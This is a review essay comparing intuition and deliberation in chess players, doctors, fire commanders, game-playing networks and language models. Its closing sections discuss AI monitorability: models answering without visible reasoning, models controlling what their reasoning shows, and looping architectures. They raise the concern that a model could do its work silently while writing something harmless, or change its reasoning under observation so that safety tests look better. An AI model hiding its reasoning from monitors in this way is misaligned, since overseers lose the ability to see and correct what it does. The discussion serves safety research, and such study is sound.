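Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, measured whether deliberation improves chess players' moves. They gave experts and less skilled players tactical problems with clear best moves, and up to five minutes for each. Software then scored the move each player preferred at the start and the move the player finally chose. Both groups chose significantly better moves after thinking, on both easy and difficult problems. Chassy and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, mention the improvement only for complex positions, so the result for easy problems may be less secure.

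The first move a player proposes is an imperfect measure of recognition. Players usually study the position before proposing anything (for 3.1 minutes on average in de Groot's study), so deliberation may already have improved that move, in which case the experiment understates how much thinking helps. A player may also mention a tempting move only to examine it, with no intention of playing it immediately, which would make thinking look more useful than it is. Calculation also helps more in tactical problems than in an average position.

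According to Chassy and colleagues, the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in the players' skill, and that of the final move for 15.2%. This could mean that stronger players got more out of their thinking, or merely that final moves are a less noisy measure. In *Knowledge structures and decision making in chess*, Moxley found that stronger players did not generally gain more from extra time than weaker players. Their advantage was fairly stable across time limits and already present at five seconds.

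A 1988 experiment by Calderwood and colleagues seems to conflict with Moxley and colleagues' results. Chassy and colleagues report that masters in the experiment played moves as good in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, as in standard games, at about 120 seconds, while class B players' moves were worse in speed chess. Perhaps masters recognize an adequate move in most positions of an ordinary game, whereas Moxley and colleagues chose problems in which there was a better move to find through analysis. Researchers can test this on far more games using tournament and online records.

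More time did not help people play four in a row better either. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. People planned about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but their play did not improve. If every added second has the same effect, the margin of error allows a gain of at most about 17 Elo points. In the fitted model, players overlooked patterns more often at the longest limit, which may have canceled the benefit of deeper search. This explanation depends on the model being right, and the paper doesn't establish why people with more time would overlook more.

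### When a familiar solution comes first

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, studied what happens when experts recognize a good answer but a better one exists. Their chess problem had a famous five-move solution, smothered mate, in which White sacrifices the queen to trap Black's king behind its own pieces. It also had a less familiar three-move solution. The researchers told 34 strong players to find the shortest way to win, gave them unlimited time and recorded them as they thought aloud.

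Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. All the grandmasters found the three-move solution, but most of the other players did not. Bilalić and colleagues then moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move solution intact. Every player who had missed the shorter solution now found it.

| Skill | Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed | Average time once removed |
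|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% | 23 seconds |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% | 44 seconds |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% | 120 seconds |

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the version without the smothered mate to weaker players. Class A players solved it 63% of the time and class B players 13%. International masters given the version with the familiar mate therefore did about as well as class A players given the version without it, although the masters were three standard deviations more skilled.

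The players who missed the shorter mate may have stopped searching too soon, rather than been blinded by the familiar solution. They gave up after only eight or nine seconds. Candidate masters took two minutes on average to find the same mate when the familiar solution was absent, so few of them could have found it in eight seconds anyway. Bilalić and colleagues argue against a difference in motivation, because the players who succeeded looked no longer than those who failed. But the search times show only that the stronger players were faster, and the others might still have found the mate if they had kept looking.

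*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same three researchers, reviews eye-movement studies that give better evidence for a bias in the search itself. (Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung* for the tendency of a familiar method to keep people from finding a better one.) A player's first idea directs his eyes toward the parts of the board that bear on it. This continues even when he believes he is looking for alternatives, so he deliberates about the wrong squares.

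In a real game, stopping after eight seconds would have been reasonable, since both solutions win. But players can't easily tell when they are stopping too soon. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. An agent that decides how long to think by estimating the value of further thought could also stop too soon if its first solution looks complete.

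### Doctors told to hurry and doctors told to reflect

Researchers in medicine have tested whether slower thinking prevents wrong diagnoses. In *The Relationship Between Response Time and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Sherbino and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 recent medical graduates in Canada. Faster diagnoses were more often right, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. The extra time probably did not cause the errors, since doctors answer quickly when they recognize a disease and take longer when they don't.

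In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told 96 doctors in training to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The hurried group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. The groups came from different years, and the researchers did not assign doctors to them at random. With samples of this size, the study could also have missed a benefit of three or four percentage points, but not a large one.

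Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues gave doctors a procedure instead of a general instruction. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor does the same for alternative diagnoses, then ranks them all. They tested this on 42 internal medicine residents in *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008). Compared with first impressions, reflection improved the diagnosis of complex cases and made no difference on simple ones.

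Two years later, in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*, Mamede and colleagues induced diagnostic errors and tested whether reflection corrected them. Residents studied six cases with a diagnosis attached, then gave quick diagnoses for eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalikes and 2.19 on the other four. First-year residents did not show this bias, perhaps because they relied less on recognizing similar cases. The residents' scores on the lookalikes improved when they worked through them again with the written procedure.

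Several differences in design can explain the disagreement. The instruction to be thorough added only 20 seconds per case and didn't ensure that doctors questioned their first idea, whereas the written procedure required them to look for evidence against it. Mamede and colleagues also chose cases in which a first impression was likely to mislead. A broader set includes many cases that a doctor either recognizes correctly or doesn't know at all. About 45% of answers were right in both of Norman and colleagues' groups, so many of the errors probably came from a lack of knowledge, which reflection could not have corrected.

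The later experiment by Mamede and colleagues also let residents read the lookalike cases a second time, so part of the improvement may have come from rereading. The 2008 result does not depend on rereading. None of these experiments let the doctors order a test or question the patient, though in practice a blood test might answer within minutes a question that reflection can't.

The written procedure may explain why doctors corrected misleading first ideas when most of the chess players did not. Bilalić's players only had to look for a shorter solution, and their attention could drift back to the smothered mate. Doctors who must list the findings a diagnosis doesn't explain have to attend to evidence they might otherwise overlook because of their first idea. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments compares the two kinds of instruction on the same task, but it would be easy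 to test with chess players or language models.

### When extra time pays, and how far models resemble people

Extra time helped in these experiments when people knew enough to find a better answer and their first idea was not already good enough. It helped less when they had no use for it. The kind of task probably matters as well. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, compared intuition with analysis in judging basketball and in telling real designer handbags from fakes. They chose these tasks because people cannot easily break them into parts. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the field well. A chess line or a list of symptoms is easier to work through in parts. It is also easier to put into words than a face, the classic material in studies of verbal overshadowing.

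The comparison between human experts and language models is weakest on memory. A chess player calculates without touching the pieces and has to hold each imagined position in a short-term memory with room for only a few chunks. A model can reread whatever it has written. A player who calculates silently is more like a model that must answer without a chain of thought, while the doctors who wrote out their findings are closer to one that reasons in text. We can't infer a model's limits from human limits on calculation. Models have their own difficulty keeping track, as Guo and colleagues showed with their puzzles.

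People also tire and lose attention, which may be why the four-in-a-row players overlooked more when they had longer to think. A model does not tire, so a decline in its performance over a long task must have another cause, such as the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

Extra thinking time also has different consequences for chess players and models. Competitive players have long practice with a clock and probably learn when another minute of thought is worthwhile. A model's stopping point depends on its training and its effort setting, and thinking longer may add a few cents to the bill or cause a missed deadline. The chess players also stopped when they wanted to. Ghosal and colleagues kept models thinking long after they had reached an answer, but none of these experiments did that with experts, so we can't tell from the human results whether forced deliberation would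 have made the experts worse.

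## Field records: experts' decisions under real conditions

Psychologists chose the chess positions and medical cases and set the time limits in the laboratory, but experts at work face whatever comes up and decide for themselves how long to think. Chess tournaments leave an unusually complete record of such decisions, often including the time each move took. Researchers studying firefighters and many other professionals have relied largely on interviews.

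### Grandmasters with less time

World champion Garry Kasparov sometimes played four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. His results in these matches corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with his usual 2750, according to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026). Gobet and Simon, who studied the matches in 1996, considered this drop small and took it as evidence that grandmasters rely mainly on pattern recognition.

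A player rated 2646 should score only about 35% against one rated 2750. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas noted in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) that a drop from 2750 to 2646 would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth. The 2646 estimate is rough. Gobet added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and found a median rating of 2682, but the middle half of the results spanned more than 200 points.

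*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ratings from slow games with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for a whole game. Blitz results accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in ratings, although players had less than 5% of the usual time. Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes.

A high correlation of this kind tells us who plays better than whom, but not how much each player gains from thinking. Suppose that strength in fast games has a standard deviation of 200 points within a group. Extra time adds 300 points on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the gain is unrelated to a player's strength in fast games. Fast-game strength then accounts for this share of the variance in slow-game strength:

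$$r^2 = \frac{200^2}{200^2 + 100^2} = 0.80$$

The average gain of 300 points does not appear in the formula, so the correlation would be the same if the average were zero. Yet with a 300-point gain, a player with time to think would score about 85% against an equally skilled player who had to hurry. Ratings can't measure a gain that everyone shares, because they depend on results against opponents who also had more time. For the same reason, language models could rank in the same order with reasoning on and off even if reasoning helped all of them a lot.

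Blitz players also have some time to calculate. Chang and Lane (2016) found in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* that players, especially strong ones, spent considerable time on certain moves. Good blitz results may therefore partly reflect fast calculation.

Van Harreveld and colleagues tested whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. If so, tighter time limits should favor the stronger player. Instead, rating differences predicted results less well as time limits got shorter. Haste could also produce this pattern by adding random mistakes on both sides, which would narrow the gap in results even if both players lost the same amount of skill. Burns also found that the gap narrowed, but less so among stronger players.

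Counting mistakes measures the effect of thinking time more directly. In 2003, Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find grandmasters' blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. Gobet reports that they found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid games between the same players. The rate was 7.63 when the players could not see the board.

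Gobet argued that if search were the key to chess skill, cutting thinking time to about a sixth should have increased blunders by more than 36.5%. But the number of possible lines grows so quickly that extra time adds little depth. If a player considers three moves at each step, examining six times as many positions deepens the search by only about 1.6 plies. Even a player who relied entirely on search might therefore play only slightly worse in rapid games.

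Gobet also objected that grandmasters often lose through a build-up of small errors, which a count of blunders misses. Vidulich and Tsang measured errors of every size in the games of 20 grandmasters who played the same opponents in slow and blitz tournaments in Wijk aan Zee. The average loss per move, compared with a chess program's best choice, rose from 0.20 pawns in slow games to 0.38 in blitz. Losers of slow games averaged 0.39, about the same as the overall average in blitz.

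The tournament comparison includes only grandmasters, so it can't alone establish Vidulich and Tsang's conclusion that intuition isn't the primary basis of expertise. If weaker players lose just as much accuracy in blitz, thinking helps everyone, and recognition could still explain most of the difference between players. The 1988 experiment by Calderwood and colleagues compared masters with weaker players, but it included only three of each. Its measure of move quality also showed no difference between the two groups in slow games, so its finding that masters lost nothing in blitz is weak evidence.

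### Where players spend their time

If chess players can tell when thinking is worthwhile, they should think longer in those positions. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this prediction on about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with the best move it found by searching deeply. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference in the estimated chance of winning between the two moves. If the shallow choice gave a 45% chance and the deep choice 70%, the benefit was 0.25. If both searches chose the same move, it was zero.

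Players took longer over moves with a larger benefit under all 11 time limits. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds, the same fraction of the clock. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, but only modestly. The correlation within a player's game was weak, roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

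A player cannot know what a calculation will reveal before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated its expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and their true values are uncertain. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players took longer over uncertain positions even when the deep search confirmed the shallow search's choice. Likewise, reasoning that leaves an agent's first choice unchanged may still have been worth doing, because the agent couldn't know in advance that the choice was right.

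The researchers also estimated the value of time from how much players' chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down. A player who accounted for this perfectly would speed up as time ran short. Real players were slowest with a moderate amount of time left, perhaps because they had memorized their opening moves and played them quickly. They seem to follow the theory roughly, possibly by using rules of thumb.

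### Why slower moves can be worse ones

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players and found that slower moves were worse. In classical games, which allow each player at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of playing the move a chess program rated best. The difference was 10.8 points per minute in rapid games and about 0.9 points per second in blitz. When the researchers ranked moves by speed within each format, the decline from the fastest tenth to the slowest was similar in all three.

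These figures take into account the player, the game, the remaining time, how much searching the program needed, and how much better the best move was than the second best. In a press release reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, Sunde says that with objective difficulty held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". That sounds causal, but the paper describes an association and suggests that players think longer about positions they find hard.

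To see how this selection works, suppose a player faces 50 easy and 50 hard positions, and extra thought improves the chance of a good move in both kinds.

| Positions | Chance of a good move if quick | Chance if the player thinks longer | Quick moves | Slow moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 92% | 45 | 5 |
| 50 hard | 30% | 45% | 10 | 40 |

About 79% of the quick moves are good, compared with 50% of the slow ones, because most slow moves come from hard positions. The player makes about 66 good moves in total, but would have made only 60 by always moving quickly.

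Controlling for difficulty solves the problem only if the measure reflects how hard the position is for that player at that moment. Two positions may require the same amount of searching from a program, but the player may find one easier because it resembles a game they studied last week. Sunde and colleagues tried several other measures, including one from a program trained to imitate human moves, but none of these accounts for what a particular player knew. Difficulty has a large effect on errors. In a chess study described in Collins's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, even a crude measure of difficulty, the share of available moves that were blunders, predicted errors better than skill or time.

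In an earlier paper, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), Sunde and colleagues explained how thinking can help even though slow decisions turn out worse. As a player thinks, they gather evidence about the possible moves, which improves the choice, and they stop once the evidence is convincing enough. Players stop early when one move is clearly best or when they understand the position quickly, so the slow decisions are mostly those in which the evidence stayed unclear.

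Players with more time left on the clock also chose better moves once the researchers controlled for thinking time. In classical games, players with thirty more minutes left were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to find the best move. This is weak evidence that time itself helps, since a player may have time left because the game has been going well. Comparing slow and blitz tournaments is more informative because the organizers, not the players, set the time limits.

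Records of language models have the same problem when the model decides how long to reason, as in one of the experiments by Gema and colleagues. The paired runs by Yan and colleagues don't have this problem because the researchers set how long the model reasoned.

### Fire commanders and the first workable option

Fire commanders have less time to compare options than chess players usually do, because a fire grows while they think. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologists Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and analyzed 156 decisions from 32 incidents. In more than 80% of these decisions, the commander recognized a typical situation and the action that went with it. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side.

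Klein developed these findings into the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a commander arrives at an apartment building and sees smoke coming from a second-floor window. According to the model, the decision goes like this:

1. The commander recognizes a familiar kind of fire. This tells her which signs to watch, what should happen next, what she can hope to achieve and what crews usually do.
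2. If the fire doesn't behave as expected, she looks for more information and reconsiders what kind of fire it is.
3. Otherwise she takes the usual action, sending a hose up the main stairs, and imagines the crew carrying it out in this building.
4. If she foresees a problem, such as residents coming down those stairs, she changes the plan and sends the crew up the back stairs. If she can't fix the plan, she considers the next typical action.
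5. She acts on the first plan that seems to work, without searching for the best one.

The model therefore combines recognition, which supplies an option, with deliberation, which tests that option by mental simulation. In a routine case, the simulation may take only a moment. This approach fits the theory of the value of computation when delay is dangerous, because searching for a slightly better plan could use up time the commander needs to carry out a good one.

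Relying on the first idea works less well when that idea is often wrong. In the chess experiment by Moxley and colleagues, as Vidulich and Tsang report, the stronger players settled on the first move they had mentioned on 73% of the easy problems but only 22% of the difficult ones. Vidulich and Tsang also worry that training people mainly on typical cases may leave them unprepared for unusual ones. They cite an analysis of the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had flown 26,000 hours between them but did not recognize that their approach was unsafe. A single accident can't establish that training was the cause.

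Klein and colleagues' evidence also has the limits of any interview about past decisions. Commanders may forget options they considered for only a second, and knowing how the fire ended can make the right decision seem obvious. The researchers asked about difficult, memorable incidents, which may not represent everyday work. They also had to judge from the commanders' accounts whether the commanders had compared options. The interviews could not show whether a different plan would have worked better, whereas a chess program can compare a player's move with the alternatives.

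Experts may not know why they acted. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed into the basement, where the main fire was. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. Klein's explanation was that the room was hotter and quieter than the lieutenant expected in a kitchen fire. This is plausible, but an interviewer and a witness worked it out after the event, and no one can test it by rerunning the decision without the heat or the quiet.

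### When to trust recognition

Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgment, worked with Klein to find out why they viewed expert intuition so differently. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what will happen or what to do. The person must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

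An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular because the odds are stable and players can learn them, although luck decides many hands. Long-range political forecasting is not, because it has few stable cues. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people can feel sure of one in either kind of environment.

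Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

A language model's weights do not change while it works for a user, so most of what it recognizes must come from training. Whether an agent meets the feedback condition therefore depends mainly on whether its training rewarded actions that really worked. The model can also pick up patterns from its prompt during a task, but has much less opportunity to practice them.

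Software repair meets both conditions fairly well for common faults. A program usually gives the same result for the same input, and error messages and library conventions recur across many projects. An agent can run a test in seconds, and developers can use tests to reward millions of attempted repairs during training. A model's first idea about a familiar error therefore deserves some trust.

Other parts of the work are less regular or give worse feedback, so recognition and passing tests deserve less trust there. Some faults appear only when two processes happen to run in a certain order. A company may have its own rules, like the hotel's policy on late arrivals. Training against tests rewards any code that passes, so a model could learn the faulty leap-year rule that will fail in 2100. A security weakness may cause no trouble until someone attacks the program, and a poor design may become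 expensive only after months of changes.

**Open-ended web research** also has some patterns an agent can learn. Government statistics usually come from an official agency, and a specific phrase often finds a document faster than a general one. An agent also quickly sees whether a query returned something relevant. But learning when to stop searching or which claim to believe is much harder. Pages change, several sites may copy the same mistake, and the signs of a reliable source differ from one subject to another.

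The feedback is even worse, because a researcher who misses the best source usually never learns that it existed, and a wrong answer can look as complete as a right one. Developers can train an agent on questions with known answers, but that gives it little practice with questions that have no clear answer or no published one. An agent can also find misleading confirmation by searching for support for its first guess, as the small agent in an earlier example did.

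When recognition is unreliable, longer reasoning isn't necessarily better, since it can't supply a page the agent hasn't found. Looking for an independent source or for evidence against the first answer may help more. Developers could also improve the feedback by having people check a sample of completed searches for better sources and training on what they find.

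## Measurements with search or written steps removed

Researchers can switch off a game program's search, or stop a language model from writing out any reasoning, and measure how much ability remains. Interviews with fire commanders did not allow this kind of test, so they could not show how much of a decision came from recognition and how much from a few seconds of mental simulation.

### Game programs without search

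DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network, which gave every legal move a probability, with a search procedure that used the network to explore how the game might continue. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues rated the complete program at 5,185 Elo points and the network alone, always playing its most probable move, at 3,055. The network alone would almost never have beaten the complete program, but it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

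The network was this strong because it had learned from search. The program played against itself, and training made the network more likely to pick the moves search had rated highly. This is an example of what Russell and Wefald called compilation.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried the same thing in chess with many more examples. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move in a single pass, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

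The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why this was lower than its rating against people. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to make a mistake. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably.

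The network was also bad at finishing games. When several moves looked certain to win, nothing in its estimates favored the fastest. It also kept no record of the plan behind its previous move, so it could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move once the network's five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little search, though only in games that were practically won.

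For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included two other chess programs, each run both with and without search. Each program has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

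Search added 478 Elo points to the better of AlphaZero's networks and 440 to the better of Leela's. A player rated 440 points below an opponent should score about 7%, so search mattered a great deal. But Leela's value network alone was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search. Better training can therefore make up for a lack of search, at least against a program with a weaker network.

Neural networks handle some chess positions better than search does. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defense that the stronger side can never break. Search has trouble recognizing this because play can continue for a very long time without a result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network without search found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position a draw.

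### Look-ahead inside one pass

Removing the search procedure removes only the search that programmers wrote. Training may have produced another one inside the network, so these networks may not play by recognition alone.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's 15-layer policy network looks ahead. To find positions that it was unlikely to solve by simple rules of thumb, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 before White moves the knight.

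Leela processes the 64 squares of the board as 64 tokens, so researchers can alter what it computes for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly changed board with a different best move, then copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first. Copying a middle layer's numbers for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square would lower it only to 37%, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board.

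They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the later move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

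The first and second results matter most because they show that Leela's choice depends on the information about later moves. The third shows only that the information is there. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so we can't tell how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

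*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation into small features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Lin and colleagues attributed the mate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive considerations around one pawn. A program that checked every legal move one step ahead would have found the mate, so the network doesn't search that systematically, whatever else it does internally.

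*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analysis on puzzles that Leela "forgets", and argues that Leela's look-ahead still works on them but other learned tendencies override it. The chess masters who kept returning to the smothered mate had a similar problem.

### Language models that must answer at once

To measure what a language model can do without chain of thought (no-CoT), researchers ask it for an answer with no text before it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test that used 37 benchmarks, 31 of which had single-token answers. Astra's reasoning can't be turned off, so the researchers set its reasoning effort to low and told it to give the answer as the first token of its reply. They checked the usage records, which showed no reasoning tokens.

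The table compares some of Astra's scores with those of GPT-5.5, which took the same tests earlier in the year.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Shell commands for everyday requests | 77% | 85% |
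| Shell commands for security work | 88% | 87% |

The two models received different instructions, and GPT-5.5's scores are averages over eight attempts per question, while Astra's come from one. These differences could account for a few points, but hardly for a rise from 1% to 55%.

Sudoku scores improved much less than scores on the other puzzles in the table. A hard sudoku can require a long series of deductions, or trying a number and undoing it when it leads to a contradiction. This may be more than even Astra can do in one pass, though the scores alone can't confirm it. Astra also scored only 15% on KenKen, a related puzzle that adds arithmetic.

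The last two rows are the most relevant to agents. A shell command is a typical tool call, and GPT-5.5 wrote most of these correctly without reasoning, so reasoning can improve little on such steps. However, the tests cover only single commands, and an agent must also decide which command to run next.

### Why Astra's time horizon is so uncertain

Researchers summarize such results as a time horizon, here the length of task that the model completes half the time without visible reasoning. They estimate how long a person needs for each question and fit a curve to the model's success rate. If $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

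$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Astra was harder to measure because it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the collection has few long tasks. Its fitted curve was therefore very flat ($k$ of about 0.28). On a curve this flat, a change of five percentage points in the success rate near 50% doubles or halves the estimated horizon.

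The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

| Estimate for the 31 single-token benchmarks | Real tasks only | With ten imaginary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| 95% interval | 13 minutes to no clear limit | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| 80% horizon | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |

Overall, the researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that the assumption of complete failure did not come from the data. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra does badly even on some short tasks, so it would surely fail at much longer ones of the same kind.

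That assumption is reasonable for 96-hour tasks but less so for two-hour ones. With a horizon of 19 minutes and the steeper slope of that fit, the curve predicts that Astra would complete about 26% of two-hour tasks, where the researchers had assumed none. The estimate also depends on the number and length of the imaginary tasks. In the researchers' checks, it ranged from 13 minutes, with 20 imaginary benchmarks starting at one hour, to 1.6 hours, with a single one at 32 hours. The 80% horizon is much less sensitive, because Astra's success rate passes 80% among short tasks that the researchers actually ran.

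A single horizon also doesn't show the large differences between subjects. Astra's median estimate was 24 minutes for competition mathematics, about 6 for ARC-AGI-2, 1.5 for sudoku and just over 1 for chess puzzles. The mathematics estimate is of the same order as the AISI result described in the introduction, which was about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any earlier model. The agreement makes a large jump in mathematics quite credible, but it doesn't mean that Astra can silently plan any task that would take a person 40 minutes.

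### What makes models better at working silently

A model that needs less visible reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. OpenAI's November study examined which parts of a model's development are responsible. It measured no-CoT ability and CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to change what its visible reasoning shows when told to. For example, a researcher might ask a model to solve a problem without mentioning one of the facts it needs.

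According to the study, no-CoT ability and CoT controllability have different causes. No-CoT ability improves with better text prediction (a lower pretraining loss) and with some architectural changes. CoT controllability can increase through reinforcement learning and through training on text that other models wrote.

Better prediction would plausibly improve no-CoT ability, because much training text gives a result without the working, such as a textbook's list of answers. To predict the next token of such a list, a model must either have seen the answer before or work it out within one pass, so pretraining directly rewards calculation without written steps. This is an interpretation, and the link could also come from other changes that developers make at the same time, such as better training data. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026)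 collects further evidence that prediction and no-CoT ability improve together, and wants all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Comparing models that differ only in how long they trained would show most clearly whether better prediction causes the improvement.

The effect on controllability is harder to explain. A model that trains on other models' text may learn what reasoning traces usually look like, and reinforcement learning may improve its general ability to follow instructions, including instructions about its reasoning. In an earlier study of controllability, OpenAI warned that agents that can change their reasoning while being observed could make safety test results look better than they should.

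The two abilities matter most in combination, because a model with high no-CoT ability and high controllability could do the important work silently and write something harmless. If its controllability were low, it might still write little, but it would have difficulty disguising what it did write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Neither measure shows how often, if ever, a model that could hide its reasoning would do so.

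### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth, also called looping, is a change of architecture that has received particular attention. It passes each token through some of the layers several times, and each round works on the previous round's output. The extra rounds produce long lists of numbers inside the network instead of readable text.

If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 three times, each token goes through $10 + 3 \times 40 + 10 = 140$ layers without adding any weights. The longest possible chain of operations per token grows from 5,160 to 12,040, according to the formula from Sheffield and colleagues. Writing a thousand tokens would still allow a far longer chain, so looping can't replace writing for very long calculations. But it could let the model do many moderately long ones in a single pass.

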